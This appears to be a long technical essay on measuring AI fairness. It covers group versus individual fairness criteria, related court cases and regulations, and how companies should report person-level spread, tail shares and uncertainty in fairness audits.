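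Checking the condition is also computationally hard, because an auditor can't go through every group one by one. Kearns and colleagues show that the search amounts to predicting the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If the auditor can do this noticeably better than by always making the same guess, the people with the same predicted decision form a group that the classifier treats differently. In the worst case no fast method will find such a group, but ordinary machine learning often can.

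To train a fair classifier, they set up a game between two algorithms. One proposes a classifier, the other finds the group with the worst violation, and the first adjusts the classifier in response. They tested this on data about crime in American communities, using 18 protected attributes. The resulting classifier was still useful, and it approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a cut-off on a weighted sum of those attributes could define.

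For a reader who wants to know about individuals, the strongest objection is that two people with the same protected attributes belong to exactly the same groups. If all of a classifier's mistakes about Black women in their forties fall on the same few women, the condition still holds as long as the group's average is acceptable. Kearns and colleagues state that no guarantee can cover every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong.

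### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated for a group if the event happens to about 30% of the members it gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability.

A lender can pass this test by giving every member the group's average. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a neighbourhood each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the other 80 each have a 25% chance. A lender that predicts the average, 38%, for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood. If it lends only to people with a predicted chance above 60%, it turns away everyone, including the 20 reliable borrowers. The lender has committed the ecological fallacy, and the calibration test can't detect it.

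Multicalibration requires calibration for every set of people in a large collection. For each set $S$ and each predicted value $v$, and with an exception for a small fraction of the members,

$$\Big|\,E\big[p_i^*\mid i\in S,\;x_i=v\big]-v\,\Big|\le\alpha.$$

Here $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $p_i^*$ is that person's true probability, and $\alpha$ is now a small tolerance. Suppose the 20 reliable borrowers are the residents with steady jobs, and the collection includes that set. The prediction of 38% then breaks the rule, because the true average for the set is 90%. The sets can depend on any recorded information, so multicalibration can distinguish between people with identical protected attributes, which subgroup fairness cannot do.

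The algorithm for achieving it is fairly simple. It finds a set and a predicted value where the average is wrong, moves those predictions towards the right value, and repeats. Each correction reduces the predictor's overall squared error, so the process must end, and the final predictor is at least as accurate as the original. This is an advantage over many other fairness constraints, which reduce accuracy.

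The guarantee still covers only averages over sets above a minimum size. In the researchers' simplest calculation, which they later improve, halving that minimum size multiplies the number of training examples needed by 64. If nothing on record distinguishes the 20 reliable borrowers from their neighbours, predicting 38% for everyone satisfies the condition, and the 20 still get no loan.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this limit with an example about weather forecasts. A year ahead, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast was too pessimistic about the city's sunny days. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

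The defence works for rain forecasts and first-time borrowers, but it is weaker for a system that people use repeatedly. After 20 bad transcripts, the company can use its own records to distinguish a speaker from others of the same age and dialect.

### Treating similar people similarly

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed a criterion that doesn't mention groups at all. A system should treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that

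$$|p(x)-p(x')|\le d(x,x')$$

for every pair of people, where $p(x)$ is the chance that a person with features $x$ gets a yes, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two people in the respects that matter for the decision. If two job applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes the worry behind the rule. An employer could equalise acceptance rates by picking members of an under-represented group at random, and so pass over better-qualified candidates, including members of that same group. Those candidates would have a legitimate complaint even though the groups' acceptance rates were equal.

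To apply the rule, somebody has to supply the distances between people. Later researchers have tried to learn them from data, or from a panel's judgements about pairs of candidates, but Binns thinks this problem has arguably kept the rule out of practical use. In speech recognition, the choice of distance determines, before any testing, whether the rule permits a gap between speakers with different accents. If distance is based on sound, these speakers are far apart and the rule would permit almost any gap, but if distance ignores accent, the rule would not permit the gap.

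Speicher and colleagues object that the rule is also too easy to satisfy, because it requires only consistency, not that anyone be treated well. A court that releases every defendant obeys it. So does a court that reverses every decision a fair court would make, because the differences in treatment between people stay the same.

### An index of inequality between individuals

Speicher and colleagues prefer to measure how unequally a system's benefits are distributed, using a formula that economists apply to incomes. For $n$ people with benefits $b_i$ and an average benefit of $\mu$,

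$$\mathcal E(b)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right].$$

This is the rescaled variance from their tests on criminal defendants. It splits exactly into a part within groups and a part between them:

$$\mathcal E(b)=\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2\mathcal E(b^g)}_{\text{within}}+\underbrace{\frac12\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right]}_{\text{between}}.$$

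Group $g$ has $n_g$ members with benefits $b^g$ and an average of $\mu_g$.

They illustrate it with ten loan applicants in three groups. As before, a correct decision counts as 1, an undeserved loan as 2 and an undeserved refusal as 0. The top row of the table uses their decisions, and the other two rows show invented changes to those decisions.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Between | Within | Total |
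|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Gap closed partly by a new mistake | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gap closed only by corrections | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Originally, group 2 averages 1.25 and group 3 averages 0.75. In both invented rows, the lender withdraws one undeserved loan in group 2, lowering that group's average to 1. To raise group 3's average to 1, it can either give someone an undeserved loan or approve the person it wrongly refused. Both choices remove the gap between groups, but giving the undeserved loan raises inequality within groups and leaves total inequality unchanged, while correcting the refusal halves total inequality.

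Removing a gap between groups can increase the differences within them, as it did among the white defendants in the reoffending data, but it doesn't have to. Speicher and colleagues also compare two models that meet the same accuracy requirement, one with the smallest possible total inequality and one with the smallest possible gap between groups. They prove that if the gaps differ, the model with the smaller gap must have more inequality within groups and more in total. This follows almost directly from how the models were chosen, and it doesn't imply that narrowing the gap in an existing system will do harm.

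The index has a serious drawback as a measure of discrimination. It does not change when any two people swap benefits. Moving all the wrongful refusals from white applicants to Black applicants would leave the index's total value unchanged, as long as the number of refusals stayed the same.

The between-group part would reflect the move, but it also depends on the sizes of the groups. Speicher and colleagues give an example where 70% of the people who should not be flagged are in group A and 30% are in group B. If a classifier wrongly flags 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is only 0.04. The gap is 20 points in both cases, but the between-group part is lower when the minority is worse off. The paper presents this sensitivity to size as an improvement on simple gaps, but anyone concerned about minorities has reason to report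 the simple gap as well.

### People whom every system fails

A person whom one system fails may be able to use another, unless the same people have trouble with all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with the ratio

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}.$$

If two employers' screening programs each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and both wrongly reject the same 8%, $H$ is 2, because 8% is twice the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

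The researchers also calculate a group version, which multiplies each group's failure rates together and averages the results. This version in effect assumes that failures occur independently among a group's members, so it can't detect when systems repeatedly fail the same members. In tests on three datasets, systems that shared training data failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on a shared large model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task.

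Repeated failure isn't always unfair. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam. The measure also requires records of the same person's results across several companies, which few evaluators have.

### What a group average can show

A person can rarely tell from their own results whether a system discriminates. Suppose a screening program rejects 50% of qualified applicants from group A and 55% of equally qualified applicants from group B. A rejected applicant from B can't know whether their group made the difference, and neither can anyone else who examines only that case. With 10,000 such applicants in each group, the five-point gap is about seven times its standard error, so comparing the group averages would reveal it.

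Many researchers treat group and individual criteria as rivals and look for the best compromise between them. Binns argues that there is no conflict in principle. What divides people is their view of why the groups differ. In Binns's example, a college finds that applicants from group A have lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, than applicants from group B. Depending on the cause it assumes, the college can choose either type of criterion:

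| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare applicants' actual scores | Equal calibration in both groups |
| Unjust conditions | Adjust scores for group, then compare | Equal acceptance rates |

If the college thinks adversity lowers the scores of applicants from A by an average of 100 points, it can treat a score of 1500 from A like a score of 1600 from B. An applicant from B with 1550 who loses a place to someone from A with 1500 will object. On Binns's account, the disagreement is about whether the adjustment is justified, and the college would face the same objection if it had equalised acceptance rates instead.

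Binns also points out that even individual criteria generalise. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, and it bases that prediction on earlier applicants who shared them. Judging each person individually would mean considering facts and reasons that the model cannot take into account, and Binns suggests that anyone who insists on this should reconsider using machine learning for the decision.

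This argument is persuasive about the choice of criteria, but the 100-point adjustment still applies a group average to each person. It credits every applicant from A with the average amount of adversity, including some who faced hardly any and some who faced far more.

### Two Supreme Court cases

In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered what an employer may infer from a group average. The department made women pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for more years. Although the average was correct, the Court held that the extra charge violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had paid for years of pension they would never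 receive.

The department's best argument was that nobody can tell in advance which women will die young. The higher charge for women was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. The department added that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court replied that insurance always works this way, since healthy workers subsidise the medical care of unhealthy ones. The Court objected to using sex as the dividing line, and a more accurate average would not have resolved that objection.

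In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used group figures as a defence. Several Black provisional supervisors at a state agency failed a written test they had to pass to keep the job. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted some of those who had passed, amounting to 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. It argued that a process with this result could not have discriminated against Black candidates.

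The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each employee, and that a Black candidate excluded by a discriminatory test gains nothing from another Black candidate's promotion. The state could still have defended the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, found this inconsistent. The employees' own case rested on a group statistic, the difference in pass rates, so he thought the state should be able to answer with another. The objection has some force, but the pass rates measure the obstacle the employees faced, whereas the promotion rates cover the whole process, including later steps these employees never reached.

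The reasoning in both cases is useful for reading a fairness report, although they concern employment and set no standard for the accuracy of a dictation app. The Court accepted a gap in averages as evidence of a barrier. It did not accept an average as a reason to charge an individual woman more, or balanced totals as an excuse for how the state had treated particular candidates. A company makes the same argument as Connecticut when it answers a badly served customer by pointing to equal group averages.

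### When equal averages mislead

Group averages can also mislead about the groups themselves. Pfohl and colleagues show how this happens even when the test data represent everyone accurately. In the invented example below, a diagnostic model is used on groups with different proportions of easy and hard cases.

| | Group A: accuracy on easy, hard cases | Group B: accuracy on easy, hard cases | Share of easy cases in A, B | Average in A, B |
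|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95%, 75% | 95%, 75% | 80%, 40% | 91%, 83% |
| Version 2 | 95%, 75% | 87%, 67% | 40%, 80% | 83%, 83% |

In version 1, the model is equally accurate for both groups on each type of case, and the eight-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of cases. In version 2, the averages are equal, although the model is eight points less accurate for group B on every type of case. Someone who read only the averages would flag version 1 and approve version 2.

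Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual averages. The evaluator reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as one group, then compares the population's accuracy with the group's. If the groups in version 2 are the same size, the population's accuracy with group B's mix is about 86%, so group B's 83% is three points lower. In version 1 the difference is zero. When the researchers applied the method to US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

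A bad choice of what to control for can hide a real failure. Among the Black speakers whom Koenecke and colleagues studied, error rates rose with the use of dialect features. An evaluator who controlled for dialect would probably find a much smaller racial gap, even though the systems' trouble with the dialect was the problem that needed fixing. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model can pass a controlled comparison, because the method can't always separate cases that are hard for any model from cases that this model handles badly.

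Some people also reject equal averages as a goal. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 participants to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was 88% accurate and one trained only on patients of "Race B" was 78% accurate. The final system could be 88% accurate for both, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no gap between the separate models or had no information about them, but when they saw a gap, they often judged it fairer for the final system to keep it.

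The participants came from mailing lists in a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, student residences and data science groups, so their answers are a poor guide to what patients would think. The answers may also reflect what participants believed was possible. A system that is 88% accurate for everyone leaves nobody worse off than one that is 88% accurate for A and 78% for B, so people who thought it could be built probably wouldn't call it less fair.

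## What a fairness report should publish about spread

The European Union and New York City require some companies to report how their AI systems perform for or treat different groups, but neither requires a figure for how much the members of a group differ. A company that wants to publish one has to choose its own measures, and some are much better than others.

### Accuracy by group in the EU AI Act

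The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and access to public services. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" the system is meant for.

The "or" in the annex seems to let a provider report group averages alone, although "specific persons" could be read as requiring person-level scores. The annex doesn't explain that phrase, and it doesn't mention standard deviations, percentiles or tail shares. Another entry requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. A provider whose customers use a system every day could reasonably add person-level results there, because it is hard to tell from an average whether the same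 customers keep having trouble.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment left the entry on accuracy unchanged, but smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

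The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so the people a system serves may never see it. An ordinary dictation app is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the audit's calculations.

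If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The rule does not require a confidence interval or a measure of spread.

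One of the rule's examples shows why an interval would help. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men. The impact ratio for Asian women is therefore only 0.33, but 3 out of 12 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Two of the groups have only four members each, so one person moves the rate by 25 percentage points. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but each of these groups makes up 2.4%.

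The scoring rate also misses differences in spread. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, consider two groups whose scores follow normal distributions with the same average of 50 but different standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 and 15. The share of each group that gets an interview depends on where the employer sets the cut-off:

| Employer interviews everyone who scores above | Group with standard deviation 5 | Group with standard deviation 15 |
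|---|---|---|
| 35 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 16% |

The median is 50, so the audit uses the middle row and gives both groups a perfect ratio of 1. An earlier draft of the rule, which compared average scores, would also have given a ratio of 1. But an employer who interviews only people above 65 would interview almost nobody from the first group.

Filippi and colleagues propose looking at every possible cut-off. If the employer rejects the lowest-scoring fraction $p$ of all applicants, the impact ratio for group $i$ is

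$$R_i(p)=\frac{\text{share of group } i \text{ that passes}}{\text{highest share that passes in any group}}.$$

One of their measures is the average of $R_i(p)$ over all values of $p$. The other is the fraction of those values for which $R_i(p)$ is at least 0.8, the "four-fifths" level that American recruiters commonly treat as acceptable. Both measures equal 1 when the groups have identical distributions, and both fall when the spreads differ.

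They also examined ten models that a recruitment company had trained to score candidates from 0 to 100, using records of 77,460 people. The company used a cut-off of 50 to turn the scores into decisions. Checking each model by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, the ratio at the company's cut-off fell below 0.8 for some group, but the ratio at the median did not. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which audits AI systems, so they had a commercial interest in the rules, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

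The measures from Filippi and colleagues give every cut-off the same weight, including those no employer would use. At very high cut-offs, the ratio also depends on a handful of people. They acknowledge that weighting cut-offs by how likely they are to be used would improve the measures. An employer that has already chosen a cut-off can publish the ratio at that point.

None of these ratios measures accuracy. One group's scores may vary more because its applicants differ more in experience, and the audit has no correct scores to compare them with. The rule also excludes tools that only transcribe interviews, so if a speech system garbles a candidate's answers, the rule does not protect that candidate unless another tool then scores the transcript.

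Stricter rules don't appear to be coming soon, although the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists plans for the chapter that contains the audit rules. They cover hidden fees, tax preparers, subscriptions and funeral prices, but not hiring tools.

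### Benchmarks that score each user

Voluntary reports have mostly followed the same pattern. In 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and give its results by group. Their template has a place for standard deviations and confidence intervals, but these describe the uncertainty of a measured result, for instance across repeated training runs, rather than differences between people.

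The choice of groups usually follows convention too. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 fairness studies of healthcare AI in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (2025). They found that 90% defined groups by demographic characteristics such as sex, race or age. Only 14% used clinical characteristics, and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. The researchers also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals and identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. Person-level scores can show that a system serves some people badly before anyone knows what those people have in common.

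A few benchmarks measure how well a model works for each person. WILDS, a collection of tests that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes a task in which a model predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. The benchmark computes the model's accuracy for each reviewer and ranks models by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. A model that does badly for more than a tenth of reviewers therefore gets a low score, even if it does well for the rest.

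Federated learning, which trains one model on many devices without collecting their data in one place, has a similar tradition. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues compared training methods by overall accuracy, and also by average accuracy on the worst-served tenth of devices and the variance in accuracy across devices. More recently, Park and colleagues recommended publishing the distribution of error rates across speakers next to the official lipreading score.

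These precedents give raw figures, which include noise. They also don't compare demographic groups, so a fairness report has to combine their approach with the usual subgroup averages.

### A filled-in report

A report on the two groups that average 100 and 94 can serve as an example. Suppose the company tests 400 people from each group on 25 tasks each. Each person's results across tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the estimates happen to match the true values. The company set 80 as the minimum acceptable score before testing.

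| Person-level scores (average of 25 tasks) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 400 | 400 |
| Tasks per person | 25 | 25 |
| Mean | 100 (98.7 to 101.3) | 94 (92.7 to 95.3) |
| Standard deviation between people, corrected for noise | 12 (10.9 to 13.0) | 12 (10.9 to 13.0) |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, corrected | 85, 100, 115 | 79, 94, 109 |
| Tail share: people below 80, corrected | 4.8% (3.2% to 6.9%) | 12.2% (9.4% to 15.4%) |

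The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Below the table, the company would add that the gap between the means is 6 points (4.1 to 7.9) and that the between-group share is 6% (3% to 10%) when the groups are the same size.

The table's heading gives the unit of analysis, which is easy to leave out but changes what the other figures mean. If the company counted tasks instead of people, 27% of group A's results and 33% of group B's would fall below 80. A reader who took those figures for percentages of people would think the system served about a quarter of group A badly, when it served about one in 20 badly.

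Readers need the number of people and the number of tasks per person because "10,000 results per group" could describe 10,000 people or 400. The intervals have to account for several results coming from the same person. If the company treated the 10,000 results as independent, the interval for each mean would be about half as wide as it should be.

Park and colleagues reported an error rate of 6.17% for 80 ordinary speakers, with an interval of 6.0% to 6.4% that they calculated by resampling utterances. If the speakers' individual error rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, an interval that allowed for differences between speakers would run from about 5.1% to 7.3%. Their main comparisons held when they resampled speakers, but a reader who wants to know how the system would do for 80 other people needs the wider interval.

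Without the correction for noise, the standard deviation between people would be 13.4 instead of 12. The correction matters more for the tail share, because with the raw scores 6.8% of group A and 14.8% of group B would fall below the minimum.

Percentiles are easier to picture than a standard deviation, and they don't depend on choosing a minimum. They also reveal skew. When the median is much better than the mean, as it was for the lipreading system, a minority of people with very bad results is probably responsible. The corrected percentiles and tail shares in the table assume that scores follow a bell curve. If they clearly don't, the company needs a method that estimates the shape of the distribution, and it should publish a range when there are few tasks per person.

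A fairness report should publish the between-group share to caution readers against predicting one person's score from their group. It should list the group sizes beside the share, because the share depends on them.

Finally, a plot can show patterns that summary statistics can miss, such as a cluster of people far below everyone else. Park and colleagues sorted their 106 speakers by error rate and drew a line at the median. The company could draw a sorted row of points for each of the two groups, with a line at 80. Raw scores vary more than true scores, so the caption should give the number of tasks per person, and the company could draw the corrected distribution as a curve over the points.

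### Writing about the results

A good table can still lead to bad sentences. The left-hand column below contains three that a company might write about these results.

| Draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Users in group B get worse results than users in group A. | Group B's average was 6 points lower than group A's. In about 36% of random pairs, the member of group B would have the higher score. |
| Group accounts for only 6% of the variation, so the system is fair to both groups. | Group is a poor guide to one person's score, but members of group B are about two and a half times as likely to score below the minimum. |
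| The system fails 12% of group B because of their accents. | An estimated 12% of group B (9% to 15%) average below 80 on the test tasks. The test did not establish why. |

The first draft commits the ecological fallacy by turning a difference between averages into a statement about everyone. Adding "on average" would make the statement true, but many readers skip those words and are less likely to miss the 36%.

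The second draft makes the opposite mistake by treating a small between-group share as proof of fairness. In the third, "fails" suggests that the system never works for these people, when it may handle many of their tasks well. Blaming accents is also premature, because the company hasn't tested that cause. To do so, it would have to compare people with different accents who performed the same tasks in similar conditions.

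### Privacy in small groups

Publishing more detail about small groups can expose individuals. If a group has four people and the report gives their scoring rate as 0%, anyone who knows who took part also knows that all four scored at or below the median. In a group of ten, the 10th percentile is close to one person's score. A plot of individual scores makes this worse because colleagues may be able to guess whose score is the lowest.

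Leaving a small group out of a report doesn't always protect its members. If the report gives the total for all users and the figures for every other group, a reader can calculate the missing group's figures by subtraction. New York's rule doesn't protect them either, because the employer must still publish the number of applicants and the rate for any group that the auditor excludes from the ratios.

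A sensible policy is to publish percentiles and plots only for groups above a fixed size. In a group of 50, for example, about five people score below the 10th percentile, so the figure doesn't identify any one of them. For smaller groups, the company can publish the mean, an interval and the number of people, and let an outside auditor see the rest in confidence. It could also merge small groups, as Herron and colleagues suggest for groups with too few speakers, though they admit that an "other" category obscures the people in it.

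The law limits what companies can do with data on race or health even before they publish anything. In the EU, the July 2026 amendment lets more companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid analysis of ethnic minorities. A company that can't record ethnicity can still publish the spread and the tail share across all its users. Those figures would show how many people the system serves badly, but wouldn't reveal a gap between ethnic groups.

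### The cost of repeated measurement

Collecting 25 results from each person may cost more than collecting one. Herron and colleagues mention another team that defends scoring individual utterances because it is simpler. For a fixed number of results, collecting more from each person also makes the group mean less precise. With 400 people doing 25 tasks each, the interval for group A's mean is 1.3 points either side, whereas with 10,000 people doing one task each it would be about 0.6.

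But recruiting people usually costs more than asking them to do another task. If it costs $20 to recruit someone and $0.50 to collect and check each result, testing 400 people on 25 tasks each costs $13,000 per group, while testing 10,000 people on one task each costs $205,000.

A company that already has thousands of participants can combine the two designs. Suppose 8,000 people in a group do one task each and another 200 do ten each, again giving 10,000 results. The interval for the mean would be about 0.7 points either side, almost as narrow as with 10,000 separate people. The 200 people who did ten tasks would also provide an estimate of the standard deviation between people, with an interval of about 10 to 14. That estimate is rough, but it would be enough to tell a group whose members get similar service from one whose members get widely different service.

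The participants who do ten tasks should be a random sample of the group. If the company retests only enthusiastic volunteers, it may miss the people who gave up because the system kept failing them.

### Minimums chosen to flatter

The tail share depends on the minimum, so a company could choose one that makes its system look good. The effect isn't always obvious, as the same two groups show:

| Minimum | Group A below it | Group B below it | Difference | Ratio |
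|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 points | 3.7 |
| 80 | 4.8% | 12.2% | 7.4 points | 2.5 |
| 90 | 20.2% | 36.9% | 16.7 points | 1.8 |

A company that wanted to play down the gap could set the minimum at 70 and quote the difference of 1.7 points, or set it at 90 and quote the ratio of 1.8. Someone who wanted to exaggerate the gap could quote the ratio at 70 or the difference at 90.

The best protection is to set the minimum, and give a reason for it, in a dated test plan before anyone sees the results. For a dictation app, the minimum might be the accuracy below which correcting the transcript takes longer than typing the text. The report should then give both tail shares, so readers can calculate the difference and the ratio. It should also give both shares for a higher and a lower minimum.

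The minimum should also be an absolute standard. New York's scoring rate compares applicants with the median of the whole sample, which may suit a competition for jobs. The median would not work as a minimum for quality of service, because about half of all users fall below it whether the system works well for everyone or for no one.

### Spread as an excuse for a gap

The most serious objection to reporting spread is that companies will use it to excuse real disparities. A company could truthfully report in a press release that 94% of the variance is within groups and that the two groups' scores overlap by 80%. Readers might well conclude there is nothing to fix.

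Common fairness ratios can also be falsely reassuring. In the example, 95.2% of group A and 87.8% of group B meet the minimum score of 80. The ratio of those shares is 0.92, above the four-fifths level, yet members of group B are two and a half times as likely to fall below the minimum. A ratio of success rates will nearly always look good when most people in both groups get acceptable service.

The company should still publish the spread, because without it readers would go back to treating the average as a description of every member. Wherever the company mentions the overlap or the between-group share, it should also publish the gap and both tail shares. An executive who reads that 94% of the variance is within groups should find the tail shares, 4.8% and 12.2%, in the same paragraph.

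A wide spread is also a reason to do more than close the gap between the averages, which might not help any of the people below the minimum. The 4.8% of group A who fall below it need help as much as the 12.2% of group B who do. The company could look for what badly served people in both groups have in common, as well as what makes the problem more frequent in group B.

### When each person supplied one item

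Many existing test sets contain one item per person, and most hiring audits have one score per applicant. The evaluator can still publish the number of people, the subgroup averages and the intervals, but the data don't support a corrected standard deviation or a precise tail share.

They do set limits, which are worth publishing. Suppose each person makes one request, and 12.2% of group B's requests fail. The company considers a failure rate above 30% unacceptable for any user. If a fraction $s$ of the group have failure rates above 30%, those people alone contribute at least $0.3s$ to the group's average, so

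$$0.3\,s\le 0.122,\qquad s\le 0.41.$$

The tail share could therefore be anything from zero, if every member's requests fail 12.2% of the time, to about 41%. For group A, with an average failure rate of 4.8%, the upper limit is 16%. The ranges overlap, so the data show that group B's requests fail more often without showing which group has more people with unacceptable service. (Uncertainty in the two averages widens both ranges slightly.)

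For graded scores, the spread between people can be no larger than the spread of single results, as long as the noise in one person's result is unrelated to that person's true score. In the example, single results have a standard deviation of about 32, so the standard deviation between people could be anything from zero to about 32. The true figure is 12, far below that limit.

The evaluator can publish a histogram of single results as long as they label it as showing results, not people. They could write, "12.2% of requests from group B failed. Each person made one request, so we do not know whether the same people would have trouble again." Retesting 200 randomly chosen people from each group would begin to answer that question.
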